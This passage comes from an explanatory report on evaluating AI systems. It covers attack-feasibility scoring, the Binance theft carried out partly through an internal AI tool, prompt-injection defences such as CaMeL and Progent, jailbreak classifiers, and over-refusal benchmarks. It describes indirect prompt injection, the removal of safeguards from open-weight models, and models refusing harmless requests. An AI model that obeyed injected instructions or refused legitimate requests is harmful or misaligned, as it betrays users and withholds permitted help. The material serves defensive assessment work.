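Finally, the program gives each attack technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3, with 3 the most feasible. A technique gets 3 if any of its core mitigations has a strength of 0. It gets 0 only if all its core mitigations have full strength and all its optional ones score at least 2. The system's owner separately rates the impact of a successful attack from 0 to 3.

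Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to look for inputs that would break the rules' intended logic, and it found none in 302 checks. Among other things, the checks proved that strengthening a control can never raise an attack's feasibility level.

The researchers tried the framework on five open-source projects. KServe and TorchServe make trained models available to other software, vLLM runs language models, Ultralytics provides computer vision models, and the cassava project is a demonstration that classifies leaf images. The researchers scored the 15 controls for which a public code repository could contain evidence, and used those scores to rate 54 attack techniques. They then recalculated the results as if up to eight of the controls had the top score.

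| Project | Techniques at highest feasibility, before → after | Techniques at lowest feasibility, before → after | Summary score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 | 198 → 184 |
| vLLM | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 232 → 210 |
| Ultralytics | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 | 298 → 256 |
| TorchServe | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 | 268 → 230 |
| Cassava project | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 | 324 → 266 |

The summary score is the sum of feasibility times impact across all techniques. Huang and colleagues set every impact to 2, because the repositories do not show how anyone uses the software. The score fell for all five projects, but each still had at least 19 techniques at the highest feasibility level. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so the number of techniques at that level matters more than the fall in the total.

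Real changes had a smaller effect. The researchers added an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic scan for code flaws to their own copies of KServe and vLLM. In each project, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0.

Fixed rules make the calculation repeatable, but people still supply the scores. When a second assessor scored two of the projects, the two agreed exactly on 60% of 30 scores and were within one level on 96.7%. Huang and colleagues consider such differences unlikely to dominate the results. This is open to some doubt, because 7 of the 12 disagreements were about whether the project had the control at all, with one assessor giving a 0 and the other a higher score. Under the rules, changing one mandatory control's score from 1 to 0 can move a technique to the highest feasibility level. Rerunning the program with the second assessor's scores would show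 how much the disagreements affect the results.

The choice of rules matters even more. Treating every control as mandatory gave all five projects the worst possible score, 324, both before and after the improvements. Two auditors could follow their rules perfectly and still reach different conclusions because one had chosen stricter rules. The framework makes that choice visible by recording a numbered version of the rules with each result.

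Reproducible scoring lets an auditor check how someone reached a result and compare versions of a system under the same rules, but it does not establish that the result is right. Nobody attacked the five projects to test whether the techniques with high ratings were easier to carry out. The framework also counts missing evidence as a missing control, so a company that keeps its security procedures private would look less secure than it is. Huang and colleagues state that feasibility is not a probability, and they do not try to predict how often attacks will occur.

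### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. An AI tool played a part, and commentators disagree about how large a part. As Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, recounts from the company's incident report, the attack took five months:

- **June:** An engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
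- **September:** A fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.
- **20 October:** The attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** With stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from the wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved on to others.

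By 3 November, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

Some commentators linked the theft to AI before Binance explained it. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) appeared the day after the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blamed "vibe coding", or letting AI write software, because the first engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool.

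In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tool. According to Segal, the other steps relied on familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, and "none of it required a model".

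Segal's account fits the published timeline better than the broader claims do. The first engineer wanted an AI product, but the damage came from a tampered copy of ordinary software, which someone looking for any developer tool might have downloaded. The AI tool helped the attackers at one important step, getting from one employee's computer to the people who controlled the wallets. The timeline does not show whether they would have found another way without it, and it does not rule out that they used AI in their own preparations, as Zhao's remark might suggest.

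The case also shows why counts of blocked attacks are a poor measure of security. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats during the year. If the theft was the only attack that succeeded, Binance stopped 98% of them and still lost $6.3 billion. The attack took five months and several deceptions, so it would have been rated as high effort, but the money at stake was enough to justify that effort.

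Most of the steps fall outside NIST's taxonomy because they were conventional attacks on people and computers. Testing whether the AI tool resisted malicious prompts might also have missed the problem, since the attackers were working from a real employee's machine. A threat model for such a tool needs to include someone who has already taken over an authorised account, and what the tool would let that person reach. If the airline gave its clerks an AI assistant that could edit the fare table, one infected laptop could expose every refund decision, even if the refund agent was good at detecting forged receipts.

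## How improving one property affects the others

The airline could protect its fare table by not letting the clerks' assistant edit it. This would make the refund agent more secure, and probably safer, because the assistant could no longer introduce a wrong entry by accident. But clerks would have to make every correction themselves, so the assistant would be less useful.

Two properties can be related in three ways:

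- **One depends on the other.** The refund agent's safety depends on its security, because an attacker who can rewrite its instructions can remove the rules that protect passengers. Similarly, NIST treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition for every other quality in its framework.
- **Both improve together.** A model that reads documents more accurately makes fewer mistakes with fare rules and may also notice more forged receipts.
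- **One improves at the other's expense.** A lower refund limit reduces what a fraudster can take, but sends more honest passengers to staff.

Assessors often assume the third relation when one score rises and another falls. That pattern alone does not show that the loss was necessary.

### The Pareto frontier

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that no other option dominates. Moving from one option on the frontier to another that improves one property always means accepting less of another property. Only systems on the frontier can demonstrate a real trade-off, because for any other system there is an option that improves at least one property without making any property worse.

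For example, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Their attack program revised its hidden instructions based on which ones had worked. The table gives pooled results for GPT-4o-mini on 57 harmless tasks and 389 attack cases in simulated banking, workplace messaging and travel, leaving out two defences that others dominate.

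| Defence | Method | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeed | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Repeats the user's request in the prompt | 68.4% | 40.4% | Yes |
| None | | 66.7% | 52.4% | No |
| DataFilter | A language model cleans incoming text | 64.9% | 33.4% | Yes |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent can use, and how | 63.2% | 7.7% | Yes |
| ROPE | Requires sensitive details to come from the user | 59.6% | 4.4% | Yes |
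| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan, with a model judging changes | 49.1% | 6.4% | No |
| ProtectAI | A classifier removes suspicious text | 47.4% | 15.4% | No |
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious text | 43.9% | 28.0% | No |
| CaMeL | Controls where untrusted data can go | 26.3% | Under 1% | Yes |

Better security does not always require a large loss in performance. Installing PIGuard would reduce an airline's task completion by 23 percentage points, whereas Progent would reduce it by only 3.5 points and let through about a quarter as many attacks. Moving from PIGuard to Progent therefore improves both properties, but moving from Progent to CaMeL improves security while greatly reducing task completion. The airline cannot choose between Progent and CaMeL from the frontier alone, because the choice depends on how much it values each property.

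Small differences could also change which options are on the frontier. Reminder's lead over no defence is one task out of 57, which could easily be chance. Ma and several of the same colleagues also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful. The frontier includes only options that have been tested, so a new defence could dominate any of them.

### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

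The best-known trade-off between performance and security comes from image recognition, where an attacker can make a model misclassify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for one artificial set of data. One feature of each item matches the correct label with probability *p*, and the attacker cannot reverse it. Many other features are individually weak clues but together almost determine the label, and the attacker can reverse them all with small changes. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then:

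accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that used only the dependable feature would be 95% accurate with or without an attack.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) divided the error rate under attack into two parts: errors the classifier makes without an attack, and correct answers so close to its decision boundary that a small change to the input reverses them. Their training method let developers choose how much weight to give the second part. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, increasing that weight raised accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 56.6% but lowered accuracy without an attack from 88.6% to 84.9%.

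Later work showed that each result could be improved on accuracy or robustness without losing any of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that pictures of different classes in common datasets differ by more than the attacker is allowed to change. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust in principle, and they attributed the observed trade-off to training methods. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 94% ordinary accuracy and 74% under a stronger set of attacks by using larger models and more training data, including synthetic images.

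Classifiers trained to resist attacks are still somewhat less accurate than the best ordinary ones, which score close to 100% on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, partly because even people can't recognize the original object in some altered pictures.

### What defences cost an agent

Defences can reduce an agent's performance, for example by filtering out harmless text that the agent needs. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a result from AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the table, in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

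CaMeL defends AI agents against prompt injection without needing to recognise attacks. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task, a second model processes untrusted material, and fixed rules check the data before each tool call. Its developers, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this kind of performance loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

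Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more. It caused the largest drop of any defence on four of their five main models, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 completion fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Ma and colleagues mostly used small, cheap models, which are likely to write worse programs. An airline would need to test the defence with the model it plans to use.

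A defence can also greatly reduce performance while adding little security. Without any defence, only 1.8% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. DRIFT lowered that to 1.5% but cut completion of harmless tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%.

Training a model to ignore injected instructions can have side effects that don't show up on agent benchmarks. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, examined SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow injected text. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, SecAlign seemed to improve both performance and security. Llama-3.3-70B's task completion rose from 53.7% to 67.0%, and successful attacks fell from 23.1% to 2.1%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, the model's accuracy barely changed when it saw no examples, but fell from 56.3% to 16.1% when five solved examples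 came before each question. The model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question.

Shilov and colleagues' own defence changes how strongly parts of the model attend to untrusted text. It kept 54.8% accuracy on the same MMLU-Pro test and cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 0.9%. However, on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it reduced task completion from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. Neither defence is better on all these tests, but an assessor who ran only one test could easily conclude that one was better overall.

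*RAISED* (2026) describes two ways such training can reduce usefulness. The training can change a model's answers to ordinary questions, and it can cause an agent to leave tasks unfinished when it legitimately needs guidance from a tool's output. For example, the refund agent might ignore a booking system's message asking it to confirm the passenger's date of birth.

Performance may also drop suddenly as a defence becomes stronger. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity. For one Qwen model, it found a "cost cliff", a range of strengths at which completion of harmless tasks fell by more than 19 percentage points. Testing a defence at several strengths shows whether a slightly weaker setting would avoid most of the loss.

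### Safety training, reasoning and refusals

Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, direct refusals lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 percentage points. Training on examples that included step-by-step reasoning lowered it by only about 7, but the model then answered many more harmful requests. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the training examples, and it may be smaller for developers who mix safety training with other kinds of training.

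The more familiar drawback is *over-refusal*, in which a model rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the request sounds violent. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tested dozens of models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order, −1 means that the orders are opposite, and about 0 means that they are unrelated.

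That result shows a tendency among existing models, not a limit on what is possible. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though running costs rose by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing power. These classifiers target a narrow range of dangerous subjects, which makes it easier to let harmless requests through. A filter for all possible misuse would probably make more mistakes.

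Some safety scores reward excessive caution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines a model's recall and precision in finding unsafe records. If a proportion π of the records are unsafe, a system that labels everything unsafe scores:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

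A system that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690 on R-Judge, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than five of the 21 models tested. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is only 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also show that a trade-off can easily appear in a small sample by chance. Among seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless records, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of those 18 models at random, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

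### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also limit misuse by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had done this with material on cyberattacks (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Leaving out this material lowered the new model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%.

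Removing the material undid about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, and the new model is still much better at hacking than the old one. The lower score can be good or bad depending on the user, because a company looking for weaknesses in its own systems needs many of the same skills as an attacker. To measure the loss of useful skills, an assessor would also compare the versions with and without the material on ordinary programming and defensive security work.

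As Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the model's weights became public on 4 November. Publishing weights makes other safeguards easier to remove. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, people can cheaply strip refusal training out of open-weight models and switch off separate monitoring. The institute reports early evidence that leaving some harmful material out of the training data can prevent dangerous abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precisely and effectively this works in practice. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material.

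### When safety and security conflict

A measure that prevents accidents can give an attacker a new target. NIST lists the ability to shut a system down among its approaches to safety, and availability among the conditions for security. The airline's booking software blocks the refund agent after 20 cancellations in an hour, to limit the damage from a wrong entry in the fare table. An attacker could buy 20 refundable tickets, cancel them all within an hour and stop the agent from cancelling anyone else's flights until a clerk restarts it. Because the tickets are refundable, repeating the attack would cost almost nothing.

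Raising the limit to 200 would make the attack ten times as much work, but would also let an error cancel ten times as many flights before the block takes effect. The airline could instead keep the limit at 20 and allow each account only two cancellations an hour, so that an attacker would need ten accounts. It could also send requests straight to staff whenever the block is on. These changes make the attack harder or less harmful without letting an error cancel more flights, so the original design was not on the frontier.

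Narrower permissions can improve both safety and security. If an AI agent can cancel only bookings that belong to the passenger it is talking to, neither a misread booking number nor a hidden instruction in an attachment can make it cancel a stranger's booking. But this restriction reduces performance, because the agent can no longer help a passenger whose partner made the booking.

Restricting an agent reduces task completion more for some kinds of work than for others. Progent, which enforces such restrictions, lowered completion of harmless tasks by no more than 7 points in the banking, messaging and travel tests. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, where an agent often learns only partway through which tools it needs, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE did better on both completion and security, keeping the rate at 43.3% and letting fewer attacks through. A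 company with a narrow, predictable task can restrict its agent with much less loss of task completion than one that wants a general assistant.

### When safety scores follow capability

More capable models often score better on safety tests too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They combined each model's results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. Across dozens of models, they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with safety scores set so that higher meant safer.

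| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
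| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely related to capability. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing". Some safety scores fell as capability rose, which shows that capability can also increase risk. For example, a more capable model can provide more biological knowledge that could be misused.

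The link between capability and security is weak. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31 and not statistically significant, although more capable Claude models were harder to attack than less capable ones. UK AISI also found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The two findings may not be independent, because both use data from competitions run with the security company Gray Swan.

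Evidence conflicts on whether more capable agents are safer overall. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models generally behaved more safely in long computer tasks, but it excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task.

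Wang and colleagues compared newer models using a capability score based on two knowledge tests. The score had a correlation of +0.60 with success on customer service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Adding about 20 more models changed the correlation to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, so even the direction of the relationship with safety is uncertain. The correlations also depended on the metric. On R-Judge, one of the knowledge tests had a correlation of +0.71 with balanced accuracy but only +0.16 with the share of harmless records that models recognised.

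A safety score can be valid even if it rises with capability. If a more capable driving model makes fewer harmful mistakes, passengers benefit. But an assessor who treats the two scores as separate evidence and adds them together counts the same improvement twice.

The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to measure predictability, is an example. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between Brier scores and accuracy across language models, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. If *c* is a model's stated confidence and a(c) is its actual accuracy at that confidence, then:

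Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

Suppose the refund agent always reports its true average accuracy as its confidence, and an update raises that accuracy from 80% to 90%. Predictability rises from 0.84 to 0.91. An assessor who averages accuracy and predictability would report an improvement from 0.82 to 0.905. Of that 8.5-point gain, 3.5 points come from predictability, although staff are no better able to tell which decisions to check. Replacing predictability with calibration would avoid the double count, because calibration is 1 both before and after the update.

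Double counting can also happen when schemes define properties broadly. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) includes security within safety, so an assessor who adds a separate security score could count the same jailbreak test twice. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how new safety benchmarks correlate with capability. An assessor can also compare models of similar capability, because differences in their safety scores are more likely to reflect something other than general ability.

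## Rules for combining the results

An assessor usually has to make one decision from several results. For example, an airline choosing between two AI refund agents may find that one is more accurate and the other is harder to attack. To compare them overall, it needs an *aggregation rule*, which combines results on several properties into one. The same test results can favour different agents under different rules, so an overall score means little to a reader who does not know how the assessors calculated it.

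### Putting unlike measurements on one scale

Most rules need all the results in the same units. Accuracy is a percentage, response time is in seconds, and a clerk's opinion of the agent's explanations may only be "good" or "poor". Assessors usually convert each result to a score between 0 and 1, or to one of a few bands. A common method is to choose a worst value that scores 0 and a best value that scores 1, and to place everything else in proportion:

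score = (result − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

If a 60-second wait scores 0 and an instant reply scores 1, a 15-second wait scores 0.75. This scoring assumes that every second saved is worth the same. Passengers may not notice the difference between two seconds and four, but many may give up after 30. The end points also matter, because a narrower range gives each second more weight.

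Sorting results into bands involves similar judgements. The unified framework that Raza and colleagues published in September 2026 has five bands, from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), and converts different kinds of metric differently. A rate that should be high, such as task success, is "good" from 60% and "excellent" from 80%. A rate that should be low is "excellent" below 5% and "unacceptable" from 40%. If an agent resists 60% of attacks, the result would be "good" as a resistance rate but "unacceptable" as a 40% attack success rate. The framework fixes the conversion for each metric in advance, so an assessor cannot pick the more flattering one, but whoever chose the conversion has already judged how bad a successful attack is.

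Some of the framework's bands depend on how other systems perform. If a metric measures how often judges prefer one model's answers to another's, the band reflects the model's position among the models compared. A model can therefore drop a band because its competitors improved.

### Four rules applied to two agents

Suppose the airline has converted its results for two refund agents to scores between 0 and 1. The scores and weights here are invented:

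| | Performance | Reliability | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Operator's weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Customer's weights | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

To calculate a *weighted sum*, the assessor multiplies each score *x* by its weight *w* and adds the results:

overall score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

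With the operator's weights, agent A wins narrowly:

A: 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.840

B: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.831

With the customer's weights, A scores 0.784 and B scores 0.849, so B leads by 0.065. If each component score is a success rate over 100 independent cases, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.057 with the operator's weights and 0.053 with the customer's. The operator's ranking could easily be due to chance, while the customer's probably isn't.

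A weighted sum always lets a strength offset a weakness, and the weights determine by how much. With the operator's weights, one extra point of performance makes up for five lost points of security. The trade-off also depends on the scales, so a weight is meaningful only together with the scale it applies to. For example, because no agent on Princeton's dashboard had an overall reliability below 0.69, the airline might reasonably stretch its reliability scale so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. A's reliability would fall to 0.40 and B's to 0.70. With the operator's weights unchanged, A would score 0.780 and B 0.801, reversing their ranking.

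Under the *worst-score rule*, a system's overall score is its lowest score on any property. B beats A because B's lowest score is 0.80, for performance, while A's is 0.60, for security. High scores can't offset the lowest one, but they also have no effect on the result, so a system with 0.81 on all four properties would beat one with 0.80 for performance and a perfect 1 on the other three.

A *floor* is a minimum on one property that a high score on another cannot offset. Only A meets a safety floor of 0.89, and only B meets a security floor of 0.70. If the airline sets both floors, neither agent passes, and it has to improve one of them or keep using staff. A weighted sum would still have produced a winner. The airline needs another rule to choose among agents that pass every floor. If it uses a weighted sum, strengths can again offset weaknesses above the floors.

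A floor can make a very small difference in scores decide whether an agent passes or fails. Suppose each safety score is the share of 500 independent tasks that an agent completed without a violation. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.87 to 0.93 for A and from 0.85 to 0.91 for B, so either agent's true score could be above or below the floor of 0.89. The airline could require the lower end of the interval to be above the floor, but an agent with a score of 0.90 would then need to be tested on about 3,500 tasks to pass. The certification scheme from the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) similarly sets minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk, and applies statistical tests to independently sampled data.

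With *ranked priority*, the airline compares the agents on the property it considers most important and moves to the next only if they tie. If safety comes first, A wins by 0.02 despite its much worse security. If security comes first, B wins. Treating small differences as ties can produce a circular ranking. Suppose the airline ranks safety first and security second, and ignores safety differences below 0.03. B beats A, because they tie on safety and B is more secure. A new agent C, with 0.86 for safety and 0.95 for security, beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because its safety score is 0.04 higher.

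| Rule | Can a strength offset a weakness? | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes, at a rate set by the weights and scales | A with the operator's weights, B with the customer's |
| Worst score | No | B |
| Floor | Not below the floor | A with the safety floor, B with the security floor |
| Ranked priority | Not if the weakness is on a higher-ranked property, except in a tie | A if safety comes first, B if security does |

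### What twelve frameworks do

Few assessment frameworks have a numerical rule for combining results. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which describes a certification scheme, lists the aggregation of risks among the main obstacles to using such frameworks widely. A 2024 comparison of twelve frameworks shows that there is no settled approach.

The comparison used an OECD policy database to find countries with at least five public policies on new technologies, and also drew on the websites of the EU institutions and earlier reviews. It covers frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes that give at least some guidance on combining risks. It leaves out purely academic proposals, company documents, and lists of principles or questions with no method of evaluation.

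Half of the twelve frameworks gave guidance on assigning numbers to some risks, while four used only verbal scales. Far fewer had a numerical rule for combining different kinds of risk. The researchers found three: taking the highest risk score, averaging the scores, and adding some sets of scores while subtracting others. None of these rules adjusted its weights to the application. The frameworks that did let the application affect how risks were combined gave only general advice on how to do it.

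Some of the researchers also worked on the Fraunhofer catalogue, one of the twelve, so they were partly judging their own approach. But their finding about the weights is easy to check because the scoring rules are public.

### The highest score, the average and the points total

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, used the highest score. They wrote this proposal at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. A project team rates each possible harm and adds three numbers:

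risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity and likelihood each run from 1 to 4. The total number of people the whole system affects adds between 0.5 and 2 to the index. An index of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

Leslie and colleagues add the numbers because the categories are roughly logarithmic. If each step on a scale stood for a tenfold increase, adding steps would be the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. Here are some invented ratings for a refund agent that serves 300,000 passengers:

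| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a valid claim | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| The agent cancels a flight the passenger needs | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| A cancelled flight leads to a death | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.5 |

All three risks are high, although they differ greatly in kind. The highest index determines how much risk management and consultation the whole project needs, so the project would still be high-risk if the airline eliminated two of these harms. Twenty moderate risks would likewise count no more than one. This is a cautious way to treat single severe harms, but the result reflects little of the progress an airline makes on the others.

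The thresholds are also easy to misapply. Leslie and colleagues give an example of a serious, likely harm from a system that affects up to 10,000 people. They describe it as high-risk, but their formula gives it an index of 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

The index was a proposal for a first estimate, which experts and affected people would then review. The version that governments later approved, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), is voluntary, and organisations can adapt it. Its initial rating covers a harm's seriousness, scope, probability and reversibility. The 2021 proposal left reversibility to a later stage.

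*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), a specification from the German electrical engineering association VDE, uses the average. It divides each value, such as transparency, into criteria, the criteria into indicators, and the indicators into observables, which are facts an assessor can check. Each observable has a fixed score, and according to the 2024 comparison, assessors average the scores as they work back up through these levels. Categories such as fairness and robustness each receive a rating from A to G, on a scale that VDE (2022) modelled on the energy labels of household appliances. The testing company SGS (2024) describes a further step that combines these ratings into one for the whole system.

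Averaging lets strengths offset weaknesses at every level of the tree. If A counts as 1 and G as 7, a system with an A for transparency and a G for robustness averages 4, the same as a system with two Ds. An energy label avoids this problem because it summarises a single physical quantity. The specification does not require assessors to describe the application. The 2024 comparison suggests this may be why the specification's designers present it as a measure of compliance with values and do not claim that it measures a system's specific risk.

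Canada's federal departments must combine their results by adding up points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguard score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at about 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels have stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement.

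Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at level III. With 61 safeguard points, it stays there. With 62, it passes the 80% mark, so its risk score is cut by 15% to 80.75, or 48%, and it drops to level II. A further 15 safeguard points would not lower the score any more. A system with all 169 risk points would stay at level IV even with every safeguard in place, because the deduction would only lower its score to 85%.

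The maximum points for each topic also act as weights, and they are the same for every system. Questions about data can contribute 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for a system's effects on people's rights, health, finances and environment. Under the tool's instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it also means that a department that knows less about its system's risks can get a lower risk score.

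### Replacing the formula with an argument

The Fraunhofer catalogue (Poretschkin et al.) divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, assessors first decide how much protection the application needs. They then analyse the risks, set objectives and criteria, document the measures taken, and judge whether those measures are sufficient. Finally, they consider all the dimensions together.

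This first step is a basic form of weighting, since an application that could injure people needs more safety protection than one that recommends films. The assessors choose suitable metrics and argue whether the remaining risks are acceptable for that application, rather than feeding the answers into a formula.

The assessors might argue that agent A's security score of 0.60 is too low for direct access to the payment tool, but sufficient if a clerk approves every payment. A weighted sum could not produce that conclusion, because the conclusion involves a change to the system. The drawbacks are that two teams can reach different conclusions from the same evidence and that each assessment takes a lot of work.

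### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average that gives their overall reliability score. They describe safety violations as a "tail phenomenon", meaning that rare, extreme events matter most. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm the other 1%.

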